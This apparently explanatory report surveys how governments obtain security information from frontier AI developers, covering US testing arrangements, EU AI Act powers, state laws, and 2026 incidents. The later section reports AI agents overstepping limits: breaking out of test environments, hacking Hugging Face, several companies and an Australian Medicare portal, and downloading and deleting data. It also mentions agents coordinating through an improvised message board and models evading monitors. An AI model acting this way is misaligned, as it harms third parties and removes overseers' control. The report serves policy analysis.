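The two institutes differ most clearly in their budgets. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. A larger budget pays for staff who know what to ask developers for and have time to use what they get, though it does not oblige developers to share anything.

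### What CAISI may publish

NIST's announcements do not specify what CAISI may publish about an American company's model. On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that White House officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. People familiar with the matter expected CAISI to continue testing and working with other agencies.

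Members of both parties objected to the reported order. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because outside researchers and AI companies benefit from it. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt.

CAISI still published some results. Khanna's letter cites a July page on NIST's website with results from a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. The pause may therefore have applied mainly to American models, or officials may have allowed exceptions. Khanna also complained that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

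A ban on publishing test results need not reduce what the government learns. Developers might share more if no competitor or attacker will read the results. But customers and researchers cannot check whether a test was good or whether the developer acted on it.

CAISI's unstable leadership may do more to limit what the government itself learns. According to Khanna, one director lost the job in April 2026 after four days, and the next resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST took over as acting director. Chemical companies told GAO that they spoke candidly to inspectors they had known for years, and AI companies may find it hard to trust an office whose leaders keep changing.

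CAISI has since changed its name as well, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed President Trump's order on 29 September that the executive branch say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had then asked CAISSI to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think the arrangement might bring the centre more attention and money.

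A partner has published at least one set of results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test that Scale AI developed with the centre, made up of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The results therefore cover both capabilities and safeguards, but not the companies' own security.

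### The June 2026 order

The executive order behind the reported pause created a second route for voluntary testing. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text, which sets out a process like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold.
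2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

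The order counts the 30 days from the date planned for releasing the model to the trusted partners, which could be well before its public release. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

A developer can decline to take part. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It also leaves CAISI's role unclear, because it calls for consulting the head of NIST but does not mention CAISI. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

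The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. The requirement on use could matter most to a wary developer, because it might stop agencies from using test results for enforcement, like the use limitation in the 2015 information-sharing act. But the order leaves the details to a separate framework and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer would need a binding contract to be sure of the protection.

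### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the framework, but that the administration did not plan to publish it.

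What outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they describe the main terms:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.
- The framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
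- Officials from several parts of government carry out the review.

This account leaves unclear whether the storage rules cover only the government's copy of the model or the developer's too. If they cover only the government's copy, they protect the model for a month but don't show officials how the company has guarded it since training. If developers must also store their copy securely and show officials the logs, the government would get some evidence about the company's own security.

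Theft matters little for open models, but testing them before release would be especially useful because developers cannot take back published weights. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include open models later.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A finished model is easier to test, but by then the company may have been using it internally for months, during which thieves could have stolen it or it could have caused trouble inside the company. After incidents involving unreleased models, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the Treasury about federal oversight of such models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

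A good argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well on them, or badly enough to stay below the threshold. The argument for keeping the rules on storage and use secret seems weaker. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked the president to publish the framework, apart from any parts that needed to stay confidential (ARI, 2026). They also objected that sharing it only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage.

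### When the government acts on a weakness

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted on a security concern by directing Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) described the case in a letter to the administration on 3 August.

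The department did not disclose its security concern at the time. The senators write that it was later described as a narrow "jailbreak" finding, meaning a way round the models' safeguards. They accept that the government may have been responding to a real danger, but criticise a process that neither companies nor their customers could predict. They ask for public standards, the legal basis for such restrictions, a role for independent experts, and a way for companies to respond and appeal.

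The letter does not identify who found the jailbreak, so it does not prove that Anthropic suffered for being open. Other developers could still learn from it that showing CAISI a weakness in their safeguards means showing it to the Commerce Department, which can restrict exports. Dam owners worried that what they told DHS might reach a regulator. For an AI developer, the agency that receives such information and the regulator may be in the same department.

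### Promises in companies' own documents

Before any of these agreements, the White House relied on public promises. In July 2023, seven companies pledged to test their models before release, share information about risks with governments and others, and invest in protecting unreleased weights. Nine more companies joined later. Each company could decide how much information to share.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security would also score zero if it published nothing about it, so these scores mostly reflect how little outsiders can know, not how well the weights are protected.

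Developers make narrower promises in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 committed it to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's baseline standard. In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind says it aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk that the company has not reduced. Both promises depend on what the model can do, so neither would require a company to tell the government about a security weakness such as a former contractor still having a password.

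Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve such frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would score 52%. The scores measure only written plans, and a company may do more or less than its plan requires.

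### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists four layers of control that each company should have:

1. internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
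4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord has no legal force or penalties, and no agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Audit reports go to the company's board, and the accord does not require the company to send them to the government, so officials may learn that an audit took place without learning what it found. EPA is in much the same position when a water system certifies that it has completed its assessment.

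The accord does not name the auditors or set detailed standards for their tests. If the companies choose and pay them, the auditors will have some of the same incentives as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

The accord's controls are supposed to cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as well as models that hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. An audit of that last risk would examine the company's test environments, which are part of its own security. The accord does not specifically list staff access or theft of model weights.

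Progress since then has mostly consisted of setting dates. On 3 December, officials met the companies, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* report what the White House announced:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
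- **By 31 January 2027:** the companies will have minimum standards for those controls. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

The companies agreed to coordinate through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The White House also expects a report on the risks and opportunities of AI from a new group of officials, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group has 120 days from its creation on 4 October, so its report is due around the start of February.

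The table shows what each arrangement can tell a government:

| Arrangement | Model capabilities | Weaknesses in safeguards | The company's own security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Yes | Yes | Little beyond flaws in the products it tests |
| UK institute's access | Yes | Yes, sometimes with inside help | Little beyond flaws in the products it tests |
| June 2026 framework | Yes, mainly cyber skills | Possibly, but the terms are secret | Possibly, if officials see the developer's access logs |
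| 2023 commitments and companies' frameworks | What companies choose to report | What companies choose to report | Very little |
| White House accord | What companies choose to report | What companies choose to report | What companies choose to report, mainly on controlling their models |

### Near misses

In October 2026, the government asked developers more directly about their own security when CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or security measures.

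The practices include strict limits on an agent's network access. Operators should pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights, and test their controls before relying on them. They should also voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses.

A near miss can reveal a weakness before it does any damage. Suppose an AI agent finds an open connection from its test environment to the internet, and a monitor shuts the agent down in time. From a report of the event, the government would learn that the monitor worked and that the connection existed, which a capability test might never reveal. The report would be less useful for judging whether the company could stop a dishonest employee.

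Voluntary guidance cannot offer AI developers the waiver of penalties that encourages American pilots to report incidents. Developers also have to consider that one of the two recipients of a report is the NSA, which may have its own uses for an unrepaired flaw.

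## Which laws oblige frontier AI developers to reveal security information?

An executive order once allowed the US government to demand that developers of the largest AI models describe how they protected their weights. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The executive order of June 2026 relies on developers' consent instead. The European Union now imposes the broadest legal duties, and some American states have passed narrower laws.

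### The federal duty of 2023

The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies that matter to national defence. The department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) lists what developers had to report:

- current and planned training of large models, and how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers
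- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and computer security around them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing such models. That September it proposed regular reports, which would have worked like this:

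1. Every quarter, a company tells BIS about any training run above a set size that it is conducting or plans to start within six months.
2. BIS sends questions about the topics above, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. It has seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report confirms this each quarter, and can stop after seven such quarters in a row.

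The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations in a single training run. BIS thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded either this threshold or a similar one for computing clusters. The Defense Production Act would keep their answers confidential unless the president decided that secrecy would harm national defence.

These reports would have contained some vulnerability data, since a red-team result might show that a certain prompt gets past a model's safeguards. For networks and buildings, however, the proposed rule would have required companies to report their protective measures but not the faults they had found in them. A developer could truthfully report that employees need two passwords to reach the weights without mentioning that a former contractor still has both. BIS could have asked further questions, but the rule did not provide for inspections, even though the Defense Production Act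 allowed them.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The order therefore ended before the quarterly reports had begun. The government kept the answers to its survey, which describe security in early 2024, but lost the means to require updates when, for example, a company moved its weights to another data centre or testers found a new way past its safeguards.

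### The EU's security duty

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models and others with a large effect on the European market. The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it of these models, evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The security duty covers both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

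"Adequate" is open to interpretation, so independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Developers can follow the chapter to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show compliance another way.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes the Code's main security commitments. A company that signs the Code promises to protect its models and infrastructure throughout a model's life, so that the risk of theft or unauthorised access is acceptable. It must name the kinds of attacker it intends to stop, then adopt defences that meet this goal. The goal should cover at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state.

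Naming the attacker avoids one fault of the 2002 water act, which let utilities ignore terrorism. But a developer can still set a security goal that leaves out the most capable foreign intelligence services, if it can justify that choice to the Commission.

Companies that sign also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that describes the security goal, the defences and how the defences meet the goal. Officials learn more from this than they would from an attestation, but it is still the developer's own account. A company must separately report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, normally within five days of learning about them.

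### Models that are not yet on the market

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a potentially large gap. As gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes it, the definition "should not cover" models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. The legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this could exempt the models that caused trouble in 2026, because their developers were still testing them internally.

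The gap is probably smaller in practice than on paper. Under the same passage, the duties apply once the model goes on sale, and the Code covers a model's whole lifecycle. A developer with one model on the European market must secure that model's infrastructure, which may well also hold the developer's unreleased models. The gap matters most for a model that a company never intends to sell, or one that a thief copies months before release. In those cases, the developer has at least a reasonable argument that it need not tell the Commission anything.

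### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can proceed in stages:

1. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission can request the developer's documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the developer "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.
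3. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or use independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, without first showing that the answers fell short.
4. The Commission can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine the developer, which has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

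The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The fines also apply to companies that ignore a request, give misleading or incomplete answers, or obstruct an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

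The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed rules for evaluations, came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets officials ask for the model's weights, its source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what they are testing.

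Such an evaluation could serve as a security assessment of the developer. Its purpose can be to check compliance with the act, including the security duty, and an expert with an employee's access could see how many people can copy the weights. But the access has to suit the evaluation's aims. Officials testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon will not necessarily check who has access to the server room.

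Mondaq describes a separate power to inspect premises and interview people, which applies to certain AI systems, such as products a developer builds on its own model. For the models themselves, Mondaq mentions only requests and evaluations. The Commission may therefore have considerable access to a developer's computers but still have to request information about its physical security.

### The requests of August 2026

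The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Huxiu, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests that day.

One set of the Commission's requests concerned copyright and training data. In the other, it asked how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, whether outsiders evaluate the models, and how the companies monitor them after release. Virkkunen said the security questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said Chinese companies had also received requests. The Commission enclosed guidance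 on how an outside evaluation should work.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that providers of AI systems under the AI Office's supervision need not answer a simple request, though they risk a fine if they answer misleadingly. The act contains no such exception for general-purpose models, and Rhein-Zeitung also describes the requests to Chinese companies as binding.

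Questions about a company's practices may not uncover its unexploited weaknesses. The Commission may request any information necessary to judge compliance, so it could ask for the company's last penetration test or its list of outstanding repairs. If it asks only for a description of the company's defences, it will get something closer to a security policy than a list of weaknesses. Fines for incomplete answers help, but the Commission can impose them only after discovering that something is missing.

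The European Commission is recruiting for its AI Office, which gained 38 staff around the time enforcement of the EU's AI rules began, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself.

### How the EU protects business secrets

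A developer that opens its files to the Commission has some protection against leaks. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must not disclose business secrets that it obtains for proceedings, except as the law allows. Outside experts must have proper security arrangements and promise confidentiality. The Commission must also consider an expert's ties to AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

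The exceptions are worth understanding, because they could put one company's information in front of another company's lawyers. Suppose the Commission is investigating developer A and its file includes security documents from developer B:

1. The Commission can ask B to identify the secret passages, justify each claim and supply a redacted copy. If B fails to do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.
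2. A receives the redacted versions of the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings.
3. A small number of A's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full file. They may not show it to A or use it for anything except the case and related proceedings.
4. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them, if the likely harm to B outweighs A's need to see it.

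If the Commission decides to disclose a passage that B considers secret, B has a week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection.

These rules limit who sees the information and what A's advisers do with it, but the Commission can still use B's answers against B, which is the purpose of the request. By contrast, the American information-sharing act of 2015 bans the use of shared information for enforcement.

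### California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights. Attackers can read the framework too, so it tends to describe policies rather than specific defences.

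The state also receives two kinds of confidential report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These assessments are relevant to security because an internal model may have access to the company's own network. But according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026), the law does not specify what information about internal use a company must disclose. A developer could mention a weakness in the controls on its agents or write only that it considers the risk low.

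The other report covers critical safety incidents, which a developer must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, or if the event meets another part of the definition. Otherwise, a spy could copy the weights of a leading model and the developer would not have to tell California. The harm from such a theft would come later and elsewhere, so the state might learn of the theft only after the harm, if at all.

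Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Incident reports and the quarterly summaries are exempt from public records requests. Each violation of the law carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

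SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. A danger is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who thinks the model weights are poorly guarded could perhaps show such a danger, but a night guard who reports a broken camera probably could not, and would have to rely on California's general protection for employees who report illegal conduct. The largest developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reports.

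The original versions of two other California bills addressed who checks AI companies. SB 813 would have had the state recognise private bodies to certify AI models and developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. These proposals could affect how far an agency can trust an attestation, but neither would have routinely given the state a list of a developer's weaknesses.

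### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. An office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the developers. Charnock and colleagues also list the act among the laws that require developers to report privately and periodically to a regulator.

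New York will therefore learn of incidents sooner than California in most cases, but it will not routinely receive a list of unexploited flaws. Companies can redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. Employees who report dangers will depend mainly on New York's general labour law, which protects workers who disclose illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to the public.

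Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028. Huxiu reports that developing a model can also trigger duties under the law, whereas most disclosure rules apply only once a company deploys the model. This could partly close the gap in the EU's definition. But Huxiu also finds that the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin at deployment, and that these laws cover training only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly audits.

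How much Illinois learns from the audits will depend on whether the auditor tests defences or only reads policies, how much of the result the state receives and, as in Gujarat, who chooses and pays the auditor.

| Law | Who receives information | What they receive | Weaknesses nobody has exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 to January 2025 | Commerce Department | Security measures and red-team results | In models, through red-team results; in networks, only if BIS asked |
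| EU AI Act | European Commission | Model reports, incident reports and answers to requests | Yes, if the Commission asks or finds them in an evaluation |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services and the public | Published policies, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Only if a company includes them in its summaries |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services and the public | Published policies and incident reports | Not routinely |
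| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Outside auditors | Evidence for a yearly audit | Possibly, depending on how deeply auditors look |

### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, also opened an inquiry into AI developers in 2026. When it investigates possible lawbreaking, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony. It can also order a company to file a special report describing its business, even if the company isn't suspected of breaking the law. A court can enforce both the demand and the order.

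The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and either category could cover security. In 2015, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC can treat poor cybersecurity as an unfair practice. If a developer told customers that it guarded its systems closely, the agency could ask for the evidence behind that claim, including internal reports of known weaknesses.

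An FTC inquiry can begin with voluntary questions, so its existence does not show that the agency has compelled any developer to reveal anything. The questions also need not concern security, since the agency investigates privacy, advertising and competition too. Even a wide-ranging demand would cover only a few companies at one point in time, whereas the quarterly reports proposed in 2024 would have shown changes over time.

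### What developers object to

Like dam owners, developers mainly worry that disclosure will help attackers and competitors. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developer did not intend) could use published details to evade the controls on it, a danger that dam owners do not face.

Their answer is to publish only summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. This protects well against competitors and models that learn from public text, but less well against spies, because a regulator's files can leak too, as the break-in at the chemical programme showed. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. Reading the most dangerous documents at the company's office would reduce this risk.

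The burden on developers is a weaker objection. BIS estimated that the new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on its reports. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. A full evaluation by the European Commission could take much more work, as could regular tests of internal models. Charnock and colleagues suggest running those tests after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and note that developers already run similar tests before a release.

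There is also disagreement about which companies should report. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing power as the threshold. Computing power is an imperfect guide, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. BIS had already promised to update the threshold to address this problem. A practical advantage of the measure is that a company knows before it starts training whether the rule will apply.

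The hardest objection to answer is that a candid company can get into trouble with its regulator. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential reports cannot remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads, but reply that developers benefit from finding problems before they become incidents. They cite David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

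That is a good reason for a company to let outsiders look for its weaknesses, but not much of a reason to tell a regulator about them, because Anthropic could repair the faults without doing so. A developer under the EU's rules has to weigh the fine for an incomplete answer against the penalties an honest answer might bring. Like any operator that faces fines for what a test reveals, the developer may also prefer not to test, unless the regulator waives penalties for faults the developer reports and repairs.

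## How soon did governments learn of AI developers' security failures in 2026?

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers while the companies or their contractors were training or testing them. A few laws required developers to report some kinds of incident, but the companies largely decided whom to tell and when. The Australian government heard about a break-in at one of its websites 83 days after it happened. In most of the other cases, it is unclear when a developer first told any government.

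### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into part of its systems while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. At that point, the company did not know whose model was responsible.

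OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it found evidence linking them to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

A week from break-in to notice is fairly quick, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it describe earlier signs of trouble:

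- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test need not stop.
- **5 July:** after another alert, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

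The leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or realise why it mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. An agency that received reports only of break-ins at other companies would probably not have heard about any of the three signs, yet the first came more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, early enough to fix the test environment.

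On 6 July, the day after the second alert, OpenAI did tell one outsider, the software's maker, about a flaw that the agents had exploited. Software companies routinely report flaws to one another, but nobody had a comparable routine for reporting agents that broke out of a test.

METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out all three earlier signs, so outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's account of those signs.

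### A search through old tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. All three happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

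On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. In one incident, a model had uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. The library's security systems removed the software after about an hour, but Anthropic still had to explain to the library's staff what had happened.

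Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during a test. According to The Record, Meta confirmed in early August that Irregular had been involved in an incident with one of Meta's models.

Google waited longer to go public. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal revealed them. Google had not thought that they required public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* (Hindustan Times) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company had notified the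 authorities, but gives no date. Officials may therefore have known about the break-ins for weeks before the public did.

Anthropic's quick review had also missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, in a set of tests that it had not realised were connected to the internet. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic has given METR broader access than OpenAI did, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information.

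Anthropic's first account also needed correcting. In July, the company said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. In September, it accepted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. In its July account of the most serious incident, Anthropic mentioned access to a database with several hundred rows. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An agency that wants reports within days has to expect corrections like these.

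### The Medicare portal

The reviews after the Hugging Face attack also led OpenAI to the Australian incident. Documents tabled in parliament on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises, show how slowly the news travelled. The dates are Australian:

1. **19 June (18 June in the United States):** an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending retrieved non-public data from a portal for Medicare statistics. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.
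2. **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
3. **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
4. **11 September:** the agency's staff saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
5. **15 September:** they confirmed the flaw, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.
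6. **19 September:** the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident.
7. **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. But OpenAI knew about a weakness in the government's portal for at least 29 days before the government did, and the portal stayed online during that time. Albanese criticised the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

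The government was not in a hurry to announce the incident either. The minister's staff worried that OpenAI might do so first, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both agreed.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the incident as a technical matter and so wrote to technical counterparts instead of ministers. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least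 five Australian government websites.

Kwon promised the company would now notify victims even if it had only partial information. The week before, it had told the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours, helped by new monitoring that raises an alarm during a test. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and it came at a time of national attention. Kwon also said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting, which the government was considering.

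### How long each stage took

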